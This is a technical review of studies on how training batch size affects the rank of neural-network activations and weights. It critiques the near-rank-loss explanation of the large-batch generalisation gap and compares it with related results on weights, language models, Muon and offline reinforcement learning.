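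Ullah and Welsh (2024), in *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models*, give exact test errors for Gaussian data. Let $d$ be the number of variables, $n$ the number of observations and $s^2$ the variance of the noise. If $n$ is at least $d+2$, the expected test error is

$$s^2\left(1 + \frac{d}{n-d-1}\right).$$

The expected error is infinite when the number of observations is within one of the number of variables. With 512 variables, and signal and noise each of variance 1, the error is 2.1 for 128 observations and 2.5 for 256. It is 2.0 for 1,024, 1.33 for 2,048 and 1.07 for 8,192, close to the minimum of 1 set by the noise. Once there are more observations than variables, adding more always reduces the error.

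Gradient descent for least squares also takes fewer steps with more observations. Dax analyses an iterative least-squares method equivalent to gradient descent with a fixed step size. Applied to the 512-unit Gaussian matrices above, his convergence formula gives nearly three million steps to cut the error tenfold with 512 observations, about 39 with 1,024 and about 10 with 2,048.

A nonlinear layer can behave the same way. *Conditioning of Random Feature Matrices* (2021) models a hidden layer with fixed random weights, fitted to 100 training points. As the number of units grew from 1 to 500, the condition number and the test error rose and fell over the same widths.

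The condition number may not improve beyond the square point for real activations. The smallest singular value can't fall, but the largest can grow faster. Dax shows that the condition number is likely to improve if the inputs' activation vectors have similar lengths and scattered directions. It can keep getting worse if new vectors keep pointing the same way, as they do in a collapsed layer.

The whole argument is also weaker because least squares fits all its observations at once, whereas stochastic gradient descent takes one step per batch and carries the weights over to the next. For a single linear layer with fixed inputs and a squared-error loss, the curvature of the training loss depends on the activations for the entire training set, and so is the same for any batch size. Batch size affects only the noise in each step and the number of steps.

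Comparing single batches would even favour larger ones. In a layer of 512 units, a batch of 64 inputs spans at most 64 of the 512 directions, so its gradient leaves the weights unchanged along at least 448 of them. Near-rank loss doesn't count these missing directions, because the activation matrix has only 64 singular values and all of them may be large. A batch of 512 may have many tiny singular values, but it spans at least as many directions as any 64 of its inputs. In practice the difference may be small, since Yang and colleagues found that the weight update for the second layer of their untrained networks had a stable rank below 10 even at large batch sizes.

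## What did the experiments on batch size and near-rank loss find?

Oyedotun and colleagues tested their proposal by training image classifiers at a range of batch sizes. As the batch size grew, test error, training loss and the number of near-zero singular values in the hidden layers all rose. The rise in test error is clear and consistent, but the rise in near-zero singular values is harder to interpret because batch size affects the count directly as well as through training.

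### The training runs

The experiments used three networks: VGG-16, a plain convolutional network with 16 layers of weights; ResNet-56, which has 56 layers and skip connections; and the much smaller LeNet-5. VGG-16 and ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs, with batch sizes from 64 to 2,048. LeNet-5 trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST for 60 epochs, with batch sizes from 128 to 8,192. The main runs all used batch normalisation, a momentum of 0.9 and a little weight decay. The learning rate fell from 0.1 to 0.0001 during training, whatever the batch size.

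Oyedotun and colleagues deliberately kept these settings the same, citing the finding of Shallue and colleagues that no simple rule gives the best learning rate for a new batch size. But Shallue and colleagues concluded from this that everything should be tuned again whenever the batch size changes. They warn that settings tuned for one batch size systematically favour that size and those close to it. A learning rate of 0.1 is a usual choice for batches of 128, and the linear scaling rule suggests 1.6 for batches of 2,048. The design therefore probably favours small batches, both through the learning rate and because a fixed number of epochs gives large batches far fewer updates.

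### How many singular values there are to count

Oyedotun and colleagues count the singular values at or below 0.0001 in every layer, using as many inputs as the batch size under study. For convolutional layers they use a higher-order singular value decomposition, which rearranges the layer's four-dimensional output into a matrix in four ways, one for each dimension. In the channel version, each row holds one channel's output at every position for every input. In the input version, each row holds the layer's whole output for one input. The next table shows how many singular values each of the four matrices has for a layer with 64 channels on a 32 by 32 grid.

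| Inputs in the evaluation batch | Height | Width | Channel | Input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 32 | 32 | 64 | 64 | 192 |
| 512 | 32 | 32 | 64 | 512 | 640 |
| 2,048 | 32 | 32 | 64 | 2,048 | 2,176 |

Only the input version has more singular values when the batch is larger. VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers, so its input versions have 832 singular values for a batch of 64 and 26,624 for a batch of 2,048. If a tenth of them were below the threshold at both sizes, the larger batch would have 32 times as many tiny values. Oyedotun and colleagues report the number of tiny values, not the proportion, and do not say whether they counted all four versions.

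The channel version would have given a fairer comparison. Adding inputs gives its matrix more columns but no more rows, and extra columns never lower the existing singular values. For a fixed network, the number of tiny values among those 64 therefore cannot rise as the evaluation batch grows. A higher number in networks trained with large batches would have had to come from the networks themselves.

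Adding up the counts over all layers also hides which layers contain the small values. A few small values in each of ResNet-56's many layers would give the same total as many in a single layer, though the two might affect training quite differently.

### Test error and training loss

The next table compares the smallest and largest batch sizes in each series.

| Network and data | Batch sizes | Test error | Training error | Training loss |
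|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 64 and 2,048 | 6.26% and 9.12% | 0.01% and 0.05% | 0.17 and 0.52 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 64 and 2,048 | 26.97% and 35.29% | 0.02% and 0.07% | 0.46 and 0.67 |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 64 and 2,048 | 6.02% and 10.68% | 0.05% and 0.66% | 0.12 and 0.27 |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 64 and 2,048 | 27.97% and 39.19% | 0.56% and 7.08% | 0.36 and 0.61 |
| LeNet-5, Fashion-MNIST | 128 and 8,192 | 7.74% and 10.45% | 0.00% and 5.81% | 0.07 and 0.37 |
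| LeNet-5, MNIST | 128 and 8,192 | 0.44% and 0.99% | 0.00% and 0.66% | 0.02 and 0.24 |

Test error and training loss rose with every increase in batch size in all six series, but by uneven amounts. Going from a batch size of 128 to 512 raised VGG-16's test error on CIFAR-10 by only 0.16 points, while going from 1,024 to 2,048 raised it by 1.3 points. Oyedotun and colleagues give one result for each setting, with no spread over repeated runs. Chance could explain some of the smaller increases, but is unlikely to explain why every change was in the same direction.

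The singular-value counts appear only in log-scale graphs, where they rise with batch size for all three networks. Oyedotun and colleagues describe this as a positive correlation between near-rank loss and batch size, and argue that near-rank loss explains the higher training loss. But each series has only five or six batch sizes, so anything that changes steadily with batch size will correlate with test error in the same way. The number of updates correlates with test error just as well as the singular-value count does.

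### Three variations on LeNet-5

Oyedotun and colleagues repeated the LeNet-5 experiments without batch normalisation. On Fashion-MNIST, test error rose from 8.91% at a batch size of 128 to 11.94% at 8,192, and on MNIST it rose from 0.68% to 1.77%. The number of tiny singular values again rose overall. These runs rule out the explanation that large batches do worse only because batch normalisation computes its statistics over more inputs.

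In the Fashion-MNIST results, the training loss of 1.1031 at a batch size of 512 is probably a misprint for 0.1031, since the losses at 128 and 1,024 are 0.0785 and 0.1561. Test loss did not follow test error. The network trained with a batch size of 8,192 made more mistakes than the one trained with 128, but its test loss was lower, at 0.387 compared with 0.478. This can happen when a network is less confident in its wrong answers.

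In a second variation, they replaced the activation functions with linear ones, to match the linear networks in their theory. As batch size increased, test error rose from 9.69% to 12.08% on Fashion-MNIST and from 1.03% to 1.73% on MNIST, and the count rose too. A classifier that is linear in the pixels gets about 7 or 8% of MNIST test images wrong, so a network with 1.03% test error must still have had a nonlinear component. This was probably max-pooling, which passes on only the largest value in each small patch of the image. The experiment shows that the pattern holds without nonlinear activation functions, but it does not test the linear network that the theory describes.

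The upward trend remained when Oyedotun and colleagues lowered the threshold from 0.0001 to 0.00001. They write that the smaller threshold brings out the near-rank loss more strongly. It can't raise the count, since every value below 0.00001 is also below 0.0001, but the result does show that the trend isn't an artefact of the original threshold.

Rounding may matter at both thresholds. ReLU outputs have a positive mean, so the largest singular value of a big convolutional layer can be in the thousands for a batch of a few thousand inputs. In 32-bit arithmetic, this leaves errors of very roughly 0.0005 in the computed singular values, larger than either threshold. Unless the computation used 64-bit numbers, rounding may affect many of the values near the thresholds more than the layer does.

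### Poor optimisation or overfitting?

Oyedotun and colleagues conclude from the higher training loss that large-batch networks are insufficiently optimised rather than overfitted. They add that training accuracy can be misleading, because two networks can classify the training images equally well and still have different losses. To support their conclusion, they cite Hoffer and colleagues, who found that large-batch training leaves the weights closer to their starting values.

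This argument is strongest where training error rose too. LeNet-5 misclassified 5.81% of the Fashion-MNIST training images with batches of 8,192, and ResNet-56 misclassified 7.08% of the CIFAR-100 training images with batches of 2,048, so both networks had clearly not finished learning. VGG-16's training error never exceeded 0.07%, yet its test error on CIFAR-100 rose by more than eight percentage points, so the training loss is the only evidence of poor optimisation in that case.

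That loss is oddly high for a network that classified 99.95% of the training images correctly. A loss of 0.52 on CIFAR-10 means that the network typically gave the correct class a probability of about 0.59. Such a combination is possible, but the reported loss may include the weight-decay penalty. Shallue and colleagues point out that training often minimises the average loss on the examples plus a penalty on the weights, and Oyedotun and colleagues do not say whether their figure includes the penalty.

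Some of their figures suggest that the reported training loss includes the weight-decay penalty. With batches of 8,192 on MNIST, LeNet-5 made fewer training errors with batch normalisation than without it (0.66% against 1.47%), but its training loss was more than twice as high (0.236 against 0.100). The penalty would also rise with batch size, because larger batches leave fewer updates in which to shrink the weights. At a learning rate of 0.1 with momentum, the weight decay they used for VGG-16 takes about 10,000 updates to shrink the weights by a factor of $e$, and a run with batches of 2,048 has fewer than 5,000. Its weights and penalty would therefore stay larger even if the network fitted the images just as well. Batch normalisation makes this more plausible, because it cancels the effect of larger weights on most layers' outputs.

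Subtracting training loss from test loss removes any such penalty, provided that both figures include it. The train-test difference in loss then changes as follows between the smallest and largest batch sizes:

- from 0.32 to 0.39 for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10,
- from 1.52 to 1.82 for VGG-16 on CIFAR-100,
- from 0.30 to 0.44 for ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10,
- from 1.40 to 1.54 for ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100,
- from 0.32 to 0.11 for LeNet-5 on Fashion-MNIST.

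The difference shrank for LeNet-5, as one would expect if the problem was unfinished training. It grew for VGG-16 and ResNet-56, which looks more like overfitting. Poor optimisation therefore describes the LeNet-5 results well, but the other results only partly at best.

In *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, networks trained with batches of 32 and 2,048 all reached 100% training accuracy, but test accuracy was 2.25 points lower at 2,048, even though the learning rate was scaled in proportion to batch size. Full-batch training reached only 32.71% test accuracy, against 85.52% for batches of 32, and did not fit the training data well. A theory in which near-rank loss acts by hampering optimisation could explain the full-batch result, but it has difficulty explaining the 2.25-point gap between networks that all fit the training data.

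### Switching to a small batch

In the most informative experiment, Oyedotun and colleagues started training LeNet-5 on Fashion-MNIST with a large batch size and switched to 128 partway through. The table compares these runs with runs that kept one batch size throughout.

| Starting batch size | Final batch size | Test error | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 128 | 7.74% | 0.073 |
| 4,096 | 4,096 | 9.60% | 0.226 |
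| 4,096 | 128 | 7.85% | 0.074 |
| 8,192 | 8,192 | 10.45% | 0.370 |
| 8,192 | 128 | 7.50% | 0.074 |
| 16,384 | 128 | 7.56% | 0.075 |
| 24,576 | 128 | 7.64% | 0.074 |

All four switched runs matched the small-batch baseline. The differences among them are about what chance would produce on 10,000 test images. Oyedotun and colleagues conclude that the large-batch gap is not inherent. They argue that the problem is in the activations, not the weights, so training recovers as soon as the batch is small enough.

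The result fits that view and the older explanations equally well. One epoch with batches of 128 makes 469 updates, about as many as a whole 60-epoch run with batches of 8,192, so switching to the smaller batches also makes up for a shortage of updates, which is how Hoffer and colleagues explain the generalisation gap. Switching also brings back the gradient noise that, according to Keskar and colleagues, steers training towards flat minima.

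Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, describe how a smaller batch could do this without any change in rank. They measured batch sharpness, which is the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient, averaged over batches. In their networks it rose to about $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and stayed there at every batch size. If the batch size drops after training has reached this limit, the updates become unstable and push the weights into a different region, where training continues. The loss jumps and the batch sharpness falls. They saw this in small networks trained with a constant learning rate, so it is only a possible account of what happened to LeNet-5.

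Counts of singular values after the switch could have helped to choose between these accounts, but Oyedotun and colleagues do not report them. They also do not say when the switch happened. Success after a switch in the first few epochs would be unsurprising, because almost all of the training would have used small batches, whereas success after a switch near the end would be much stronger evidence that the damage is reversible.

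*Stochastic Weight Averaging in Parallel* (Gupta, Akle Serrano and DeCoste, 2020) reports a similar experiment in which switching to smaller batches late in training did not close the gap. A nine-layer ResNet was trained on CIFAR-10 with batches of 4,096 until it classified 98% of the training images correctly, which took 108 epochs on average. Eight copies were then trained separately for 30 more epochs, with batches of 512 and a lower learning rate. Over ten repetitions, the copies averaged 94.70% test accuracy, compared with 94.77% for batches of 4,096 throughout and 95.24% for batches of 512 throughout. On CIFAR-100, where the batch size fell from 2,048 to 128 for the last ten epochs, the switched networks reached 75.74%, compared with 77.01% for small batches throughout.

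Averaging the weights of the eight copies then raised accuracy to 95.23% on CIFAR-10 and 78.18% on CIFAR-100. Gupta and colleagues recomputed the batch-normalisation statistics for this step but made no further gradient updates. They found that the copies lay near the edges of a broad low-loss region and that their average lay closer to its centre, where a shift between training and test loss does less harm. They did not measure rank, so near-rank loss could still have changed. But if moving to small batches were enough to restore good optimisation, as the LeNet-5 result suggests, the copies should have improved before the averaging. The late switch, the lower learning rate or the different network could each explain why they did not.

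### Could the rise in near-rank loss be a side effect?

Oyedotun and colleagues never varied near-rank loss at a fixed batch size, and all their comparisons also changed the number of updates and the amount of gradient noise. Their results therefore can't show whether near-rank loss causes the higher test error, shares causes with it, or comes mostly from measuring some networks on larger matrices.

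Passing the same 2,048 images through every trained network would fix the measurement problem by making the counts comparable, without any new training. If the large-batch networks still had more tiny singular values, the next step would be to train them for as many updates as the small-batch ones, with a learning rate tuned for each batch size. When Shallue and colleagues did this kind of tuning on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with 100 settings per batch size, the gap nearly disappeared. They did not measure rank, but their result suggests that much of the LeNet-5 gap comes from the fixed learning rate and the 60-epoch limit.

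For future work, Oyedotun and colleagues suggest adding a calculated amount of noise to networks trained with large batches, which they expect to make the activations less alike and so reduce near-rank loss. But if test error improved, the cause would be unclear, because the added noise might also replace the gradient noise that large batches lack. A better test would be to raise the small singular values directly, as Daneshmand and colleagues did before training, and check whether test error falls at the same batch size.

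They are also sceptical of the existing remedies for the large-batch gap. They argue that ghost batch normalisation and learning-rate warm-up help small-batch networks too, so applying them only to large-batch networks is unfair. This is a reasonable complaint about several earlier studies. In their view, a true solution should not also improve small-batch training, and it should allow training on the full dataset at once without a significant loss of accuracy. The gradient penalty of Geiping and colleagues, described earlier, comes close to meeting both conditions on CIFAR-10.

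No one appears to have published a replication of the singular-value counts since 2022. Keslaki (2025) cites the proposal in *DRIFT* but does not test it. The nearest later measurements use different matrices and measures, and they do not show the same pattern. Kulkarni and colleagues found that the effective rank of the final-layer activations in their small language models, taken at the last token of each sequence, barely changed with training batch size, while the loss first fell and then rose. In reinforcement learning, *Small batch deep reinforcement learning (2023)* reports that the rank of the learned features collapsed earlier in training with smaller batches.

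## Do other studies find the same effect of batch size on rank?

Other researchers have found that training with larger batches leaves weight matrices with a higher rank, whereas Oyedotun and colleagues found that it leaves activations with a lower rank. Only one of these other studies also measured activations, and in that study batch size had almost no effect on their rank.

### Why small batches should lower the rank of weights

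*Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization* (Galanti, Gupte and colleagues, 2022) starts from the gradient for a single training example. For a fully connected layer, this gradient is a column of the loss's derivatives with respect to each unit's weighted sum, multiplied by a row containing the layer's input. Every column of the resulting matrix is a multiple of the same column, so its rank is at most 1. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at many positions in the image, and each position adds one such product, so the rank is at most the number of positions, $m$. Averaging over a batch of $B$ examples gives a gradient of rank at most $mB$.

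Weight decay then makes the network forget. With learning rate $\eta$ and weight decay $\lambda$, each update shrinks the old weights by a factor of $1-2\eta\lambda$ before adding the new gradient $G$. After $n$ updates the weights are

$$W_T = (1-2\eta\lambda)^n\, W_{T-n} \;-\; \eta\sum_{j=1}^{n}(1-2\eta\lambda)^{j-1}\,G_{T-j}.$$

The first term shrinks exponentially, and the sum has rank at most $mBn$. Suppose each update shrinks the old weights by 10% and a fully connected layer trains on batches of two. After 44 updates, the old weights have shrunk to about 1% of their original size. The rest is a sum of 44 matrices of rank 2 or less, so its rank is at most 88, however wide the layer is.

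Choosing $n$ so that the faded part is smaller than a tolerance $\varepsilon$ gives the theorem. After long enough training, the weight matrix, scaled to size 1, lies within $\varepsilon$ of a matrix of rank at most

$$r = \frac{mB\,\ln(2/\varepsilon)}{2\eta\lambda}.$$

The theorem assumes a constant learning rate and a weight matrix whose norm eventually stops changing between updates. It assumes nothing about the data, the starting weights or whether training succeeds. The formula suggests that smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger weight decay should all lower the rank, and that without weight decay the effect should disappear.

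Galanti and Poggio (2022) gave an earlier version of the argument in *SGD Noise and Implicit Low-Rank Bias in Deep Neural Networks*. If the gradient for some batch, including weight decay, is zero, the weights must exactly balance the average of $B$ rank-one gradients, so their rank is at most $B$. They also show that a network trained with weight decay can't settle at a point where this gradient is zero for every batch unless it outputs zero everywhere or all the training inputs lie on one line.

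### Putting real settings into the bound

To show that the bound can be informative, Galanti and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 10,000 units on CIFAR-10, using batches of 6, a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.008. Each update then shrinks the old weights by 0.16%. The next table gives the bound for a fully connected layer.

| Tolerance $\varepsilon$ | Bound on the rank | Below the width of 10,000? |
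|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7,114 | yes |
| 0.1 | 11,234 | no |
| 0.001 | 28,503 | no |

The last row uses the same number as the cut-off Galanti and colleagues use to count singular values in their experiments. The bound therefore falls below the width only for a loose tolerance, and even then it is not very informative, because an untrained network would pass the same test. A random 10,000 by 10,000 Gaussian matrix, scaled so that its squared entries sum to 1, is already within about 0.14 of a matrix of rank 7,114. The bound isn't needed for the first weight matrix, whose rank can't exceed 3,072, the number of input values in a CIFAR-10 image.

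The bound is much weaker for ResNet-18, the image network in their main experiments. Of the three settings in which they varied its batch size, the one with the fastest forgetting had a learning rate of 0.005 and a weight decay of 0.006. In that setting, with a batch of one example, a single image position and a tolerance of 0.3, the bound is about 31,600, while the network's widest layers have 512 channels. Larger batches and more positions raise the bound further. Galanti and colleagues acknowledge that it is generally loose, and they test only the direction of its predictions.

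### ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10

Galanti and colleagues trained ResNet-18 for 500 epochs without momentum, cutting the learning rate tenfold after epochs 60, 100 and 200. They measured rank without an evaluation batch by dividing each weight matrix by its largest singular value, counting the singular values above 0.001 and averaging the count over the layers.

The average rank fell when they reduced the batch size, raised the learning rate or strengthened weight decay. Without weight decay, batch size made very little difference. They saw the same pattern in fully connected networks, VGG-16 and a small vision transformer, and it persisted with momentum. Galanti and Poggio had found the same pattern earlier with batches of 4 to 128 in fully connected and residual networks. One sentence in their results states the effect of batch size backwards, but their graphs and the rest of their text show that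 small batches lower the rank. They also found that very low ranks came with worse training accuracy.

In individual layers, the singular values of the weights fell into a group of large values and a group of small ones, and the number of values in each group was roughly the same at every batch size. With smaller batches, the large values were larger and the small ones smaller, so more of the small ones fell below the cut-off and the approximate rank of the weights was lower.

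The same result could have a simpler cause than the rank of each gradient. All the networks trained for the same number of epochs, so those with small batches made many more updates, and weight decay acts once per update. In the ResNet-18 setting above, with batches of 128, about a fifth of each random starting weight would remain after 500 epochs. With batches of 16, only about five millionths would. Random weights have full rank, so the remaining fifth could keep many singular values above 0.001. This explanation also predicts that batch size stops mattering without weight decay, since the starting weights would not fade. To separate the two causes, a study would need to train networks for the same number of updates at every batch size.

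### Language models at five batch sizes

Kulkarni and colleagues trained their 108 language models using 18 settings at each of six sizes, from 4 million to 75 million parameters excluding embeddings. One baseline setting appears in all five series of experiments, so only 14 of the 18 settings are distinct. In the batch-size series, each model trained on 8 billion tokens with batches of 32, 64, 128, 256 or 512 sequences, each 2,048 tokens long. The learning rate depended on the model's size but not on its batch size. The number of updates fell from about 122,000 with a batch of 32 to about 7,600 with a batch of 512.

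Larger batches gave the unembedding matrix a higher effective rank at every model size, though the change was small in the largest models. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that common words dominate the gradient of a small batch and repeatedly push the rows of the matrix in similar directions, while a large batch averages out this effect. They did not test the explanation separately.

Because the loss fell and then rose as the batch size grew, the models with the highest effective rank were often not the best. The rise at large batch sizes may come from the fixed learning rate, and Kulkarni and colleagues think retuning it could correct the problem. The effective rank of the final-layer activations barely changed with batch size, and neither did their similarity to one another.

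In a separate series of models, the amount of text grew from 8 to 128 billion tokens, and the batch size grew with it so that every model made the same number of updates. Effective rank rose again, and this time the loss improved too. So too few updates do not fully explain the higher rank that comes with large batches, although the extra text could also have contributed.

The other settings affected rank and loss in ways that often disagreed:

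- Stronger weight decay raised the effective rank. The smallest models nevertheless did best with weak decay.
- Lowering the learning rate only to 10% of its peak by the end of training, instead of to 1% or zero, kept the rank higher and made the loss worse.
- Using one matrix for both the input embeddings and the unembedding raised the effective rank of the 28-million-parameter model from 74% to 81% of its maximum, but its loss rose slightly, from 4.97 to 5.00.

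Across all the models, a higher effective rank of the unembedding matrix went with a lower loss on text like the training data. The Spearman correlation, which compares how two lists order the same items, was −0.70. Once Kulkarni and colleagues controlled for the training settings, it shrank to −0.13, which was not statistically significant. The correlation stayed significant only for the 75-million-parameter models, at −0.48, based on 18 observations. Effective rank also did little to predict how well the models learned from new text or how much they forgot in the process. The models with weak weight decay, which had the lowest ranks, tended to do best after this further training. Very low rank did harm in one case, when Kulkarni and colleagues stored the weights with fewer bits to save memory and the most collapsed small models lost the most performance.

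### Late-training decline in small models

Earlier researchers had blamed low rank for saturation, in which the loss gets worse near the end of training in the smaller models of Pythia, a family of openly released language models. In the 14-million-parameter Pythia, the effective rank of the unembedding matrix does drop sharply just as the loss gets worse. Kulkarni and colleagues trained a copy with the same configuration, except that attention and the feedforward layer ran one after the other instead of side by side. Neither its rank nor its loss got worse. A third model, trained on 8 billion tokens with batches of 32, ended with a much lower effective rank, yet its loss didn't get worse either.

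Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that low effective rank is neither necessary nor sufficient to explain saturation. The third model is good evidence that it is not sufficient. The evidence that it is not necessary is weaker, because the only model whose loss worsened also lost rank. Rank fell gradually in the third model and abruptly in Pythia, so a sudden fall might still be a warning sign.

### Muon and the return of sequential learning

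Muon is an optimiser that sets every non-zero singular value of each weight matrix's gradient to 1 before applying the update. This removes the information about which directions matter most. In the deep linear networks described earlier, ordinary gradient descent learns strong directions before weak ones, which biases it towards low rank. Muon with the full training set learns them all in parallel.

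*From Parallel to Sequential* contains a proof that small-batch noise can bring the order back. Let $\theta$ be a singular value of the product of two weight matrices and $\lambda$ its target. Under full-batch Muon without momentum, up to a constant that only rescales time,

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \sqrt{\theta}\;\mathrm{sign}(\lambda-\theta),$$

so the speed does not depend on how far away the target is. Noise changes this because Muon takes the sign after the noise has been added. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 5. If the gap $\lambda-\theta$ is 1, the sign comes out positive 57.9% of the time, for an average of 0.158. If the gap is 0.1, it comes out positive 50.8% of the time, for an average of 0.016. The larger gap now produces a push about ten times as strong, whereas without noise the two pushes would be equal. With strong noise the average equation becomes

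$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \sqrt{\theta}\,(\lambda-\theta),$$

again after rescaling time, and strong directions grow first. More layers make the separation sharper. Ordinary gradient descent doesn't need this help, because noise that averages to zero leaves its average update unchanged.

The derivation assumes that the weights start out aligned with the target's directions and that the noise is equally strong in every direction, but real batch noise is stronger in some directions than in others. The predicted delays between directions are also less pronounced than those in the paper's simulations with a batch size of one.

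The experiments on real data measure the sum of the effective ranks of the weight matrices in all the linear layers. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet with batches of 256 to 6,144 images ended with a lower sum at smaller batch sizes, at each of three learning rates. The effective rank of the product of the query and key weights rose by about 42% from the smallest batch size to the largest. Validation accuracy tended to fall as batch size increased. The two largest batch sizes had only one run each.

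The effect was far smaller in a language model with 162 million parameters, trained on 3.2 billion tokens of educational web text. The next table gives averages over three runs, first with the same learning rate for every batch size and then with a learning rate proportional to the batch size.

| Batch size | Total effective rank, fixed rate | Total effective rank, scaled rate | Accuracy, fixed rate | Accuracy, scaled rate |
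|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 42,928 | 42,928 | 40.79% | 40.79% |
| 512 | 43,040 | 42,952 | 40.48% | 40.71% |
| 1,024 | 43,182 | 43,048 | 40.18% | 40.78% |

The fourfold increase in batch size raised the total rank by 0.6% at a fixed learning rate and by 0.3% at a scaled one. Both changes are larger than the uncertainty of about 10 to 20. At the scaled rate, rank rose but accuracy didn't change, so the loss of accuracy at the fixed rate probably came from the learning rate, not the rank.

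### The studies side by side

The table compares the measurements. The last column gives the effect of a larger training batch.

| Study | Matrix | Measure | Evaluation batch | Held fixed | Larger training batch gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oyedotun and colleagues | Activations, all layers | Number of singular values at or below 0.0001 | Same size as the training batch | Epochs, learning rate | More near-zero values |
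| Galanti and colleagues | Weights, average over layers | Number of singular values above 0.001 of the largest | None needed | Epochs, learning rate, weight decay | Higher rank |
| Kulkarni and colleagues | Unembedding matrix | Effective rank | None needed | Tokens, learning rate, weight decay | Higher rank |
| Kulkarni and colleagues | Final-layer activations at the last token | Effective rank | One column per input sequence | Tokens, learning rate, weight decay | Almost no change |
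| *From Parallel to Sequential* | Weights, sum over layers | Effective rank | None needed | Epochs or tokens; learning rate fixed or scaled | Higher rank |

Much of the disagreement could come from what the researchers measured. Weights and activations can differ in rank, and Kulkarni and colleagues saw one rise while the other stayed level in the same models. Oyedotun and colleagues also used more inputs to evaluate networks trained with larger batches, which by itself tends to add near-zero singular values to the activations. This cannot happen when measuring weights.

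The number of updates could even produce both trends in the same network. At a fixed number of epochs, a network trained with large batches receives fewer updates and stays closer to its random starting weights. That would keep the rank of its weights high and leave it less well trained, which is how Oyedotun and colleagues interpret its higher training loss.

The unchanged effective rank of the language models' activations is also compatible with more near-rank loss, because effective rank barely responds to tiny singular values. It does suggest that the main directions of the final layer are about equally strong across batch sizes.

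### What remains in conflict

The studies contradict each other most clearly on weight decay. Stronger decay lowered the rank of the weights in the experiments of Galanti and colleagues but raised it in those of Kulkarni and colleagues. The difference in optimisers may explain this. The argument from low-rank gradients applies only when updates are plain sums of gradients, as in stochastic gradient descent. The language models were trained with AdamW, which divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of that entry's typical size, and this generally doesn't preserve low rank. But the two results also concern different matrices, hidden layers in one case and the unembedding matrix in the other, and nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

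The effect may also have different causes in different studies, even where its direction is the same. A language model predicts a word at every position, so a single sequence of 2,048 tokens can give a gradient of rank up to 2,048. The models of Kulkarni and colleagues are at most 768 units wide, so even a batch of one sequence could give the unembedding matrix a full-rank gradient, and the limit of $mB$ does not restrict it. The higher rank at larger batch sizes must have another cause in these models, such as the averaging of common words or the noise effect in Muon.

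The three results for activations differ. Oyedotun and colleagues (2022) found more near-zero singular values with larger batches, the language models showed almost no change, and in the reinforcement-learning study from the previous section the features collapsed earlier with smaller batches. These experiments differ in task, layer and measure, so none of them refutes another. But the 2022 study is the only one of the three in which the evaluation batch grew with the training batch, and the only one in which larger batches appeared to lower the rank.

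## Do low-rank representations generalise worse or better?

Low activation rank can explain the large-batch gap only if it makes networks do worse on new data, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. Low rank accompanies failure in some game-playing agents and lower test accuracy in some image classifiers, but one training method both lowers rank and improves test accuracy. These findings are easier to reconcile if we consider which directions a network has lost as well as how many.

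### Rank and reward in game-playing agents

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose actions that earn rewards. In value-based methods, a network predicts the total future reward of each action. Its training target combines the reward the agent has just received with the network's own prediction for the next situation, which is called bootstrapping. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded games.

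Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues reported in 2020 that the last hidden layer of such networks can lose rank drastically during offline training. In a significant fraction of Atari games, the agent's scores fell as its rank did. They attributed the loss of rank to repeated training on the same data and to bootstrapping, in which the network learns from its own outputs. Their results suggest that low rank causes low scores, but they did not claim to have proved it.

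Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) tested the link over a much wider range of settings in *An empirical study of implicit regularization in deep offline RL*. Like Kumar and colleagues, they counted how many of the largest singular values are needed to reach 99% of the total. This count is 7 for the earlier list of twenty singular values that halve at each step. They computed the singular values from the last hidden layer's activations on a batch with at least as many inputs as the layer has units. Both teams call the count "effective rank", but it is not the entropy-based measure of that name.

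In a narrow comparison of one algorithm, with batches of 32 and a few learning rates, higher rank was associated with higher scores across Atari games. When the comparison included more models and settings, the relationship disappeared and almost reversed. Some networks with collapsed rank scored as well as the best networks in the narrow comparison, and some with high rank played badly.

They then focused on two games, Asterix and Gravitar, and trained 256 configurations for two million updates each. The next table shows how much better the networks scored if their rank was above the lowest quarter, as differences in normalised game score with 95% confidence intervals.

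| Game | ReLU networks | Tanh networks | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 0.079 ± 0.018 | −0.014 ± 0.004 | 0.019 ± 0.010 |
| Gravitar | 1.654 ± 0.150 | 0.028 ± 0.090 | 0.954 ± 0.077 |

Higher rank was associated with better scores in ReLU networks, especially in Gravitar, where rewards are rare. In tanh networks the association was weak. Gulcehre and colleagues call these associations treatment effects, but they could not set the rank directly, so something else may have influenced both rank and score.

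The most likely candidate is dead units, ReLU units that output zero for every input. Like the inactive units described earlier, they limit the rank, and a network with many of them has less capacity to learn. High learning rates and small batches produced more dead units and lower rank. In a game from DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D environments, networks with tanh memory cells kept their rank, but the rank collapsed when Gulcehre and colleagues replaced tanh with ReLU.

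Low rank was also a worse sign late in training than early on. Within the first few updates, the rank often fell to single digits without lasting harm, then rose as the agent learned more complex behaviour. If training went on long enough, many ReLU units died, the rank fell again, often to 1, and the agent usually played badly.

A correlation can vanish in a broad comparison just because other settings add variation, so the experiments in which rank and score moved in opposite directions are more informative:

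- Networks trained simply to copy the recorded actions had much higher rank than value-based networks but earned lower scores. They also coped less well with shifted or rescaled images.
- An extra loss term that rewarded the network for recognising altered versions of the same image prevented the collapse if its weight was high, but scores fell.
- In another experiment, they froze an agent partway through training and let a copy learn from the frozen agent's play. With ordinary value-based training, the copy's rank stayed level while its score collapsed. With two other training targets, its rank rose and its score still fell.

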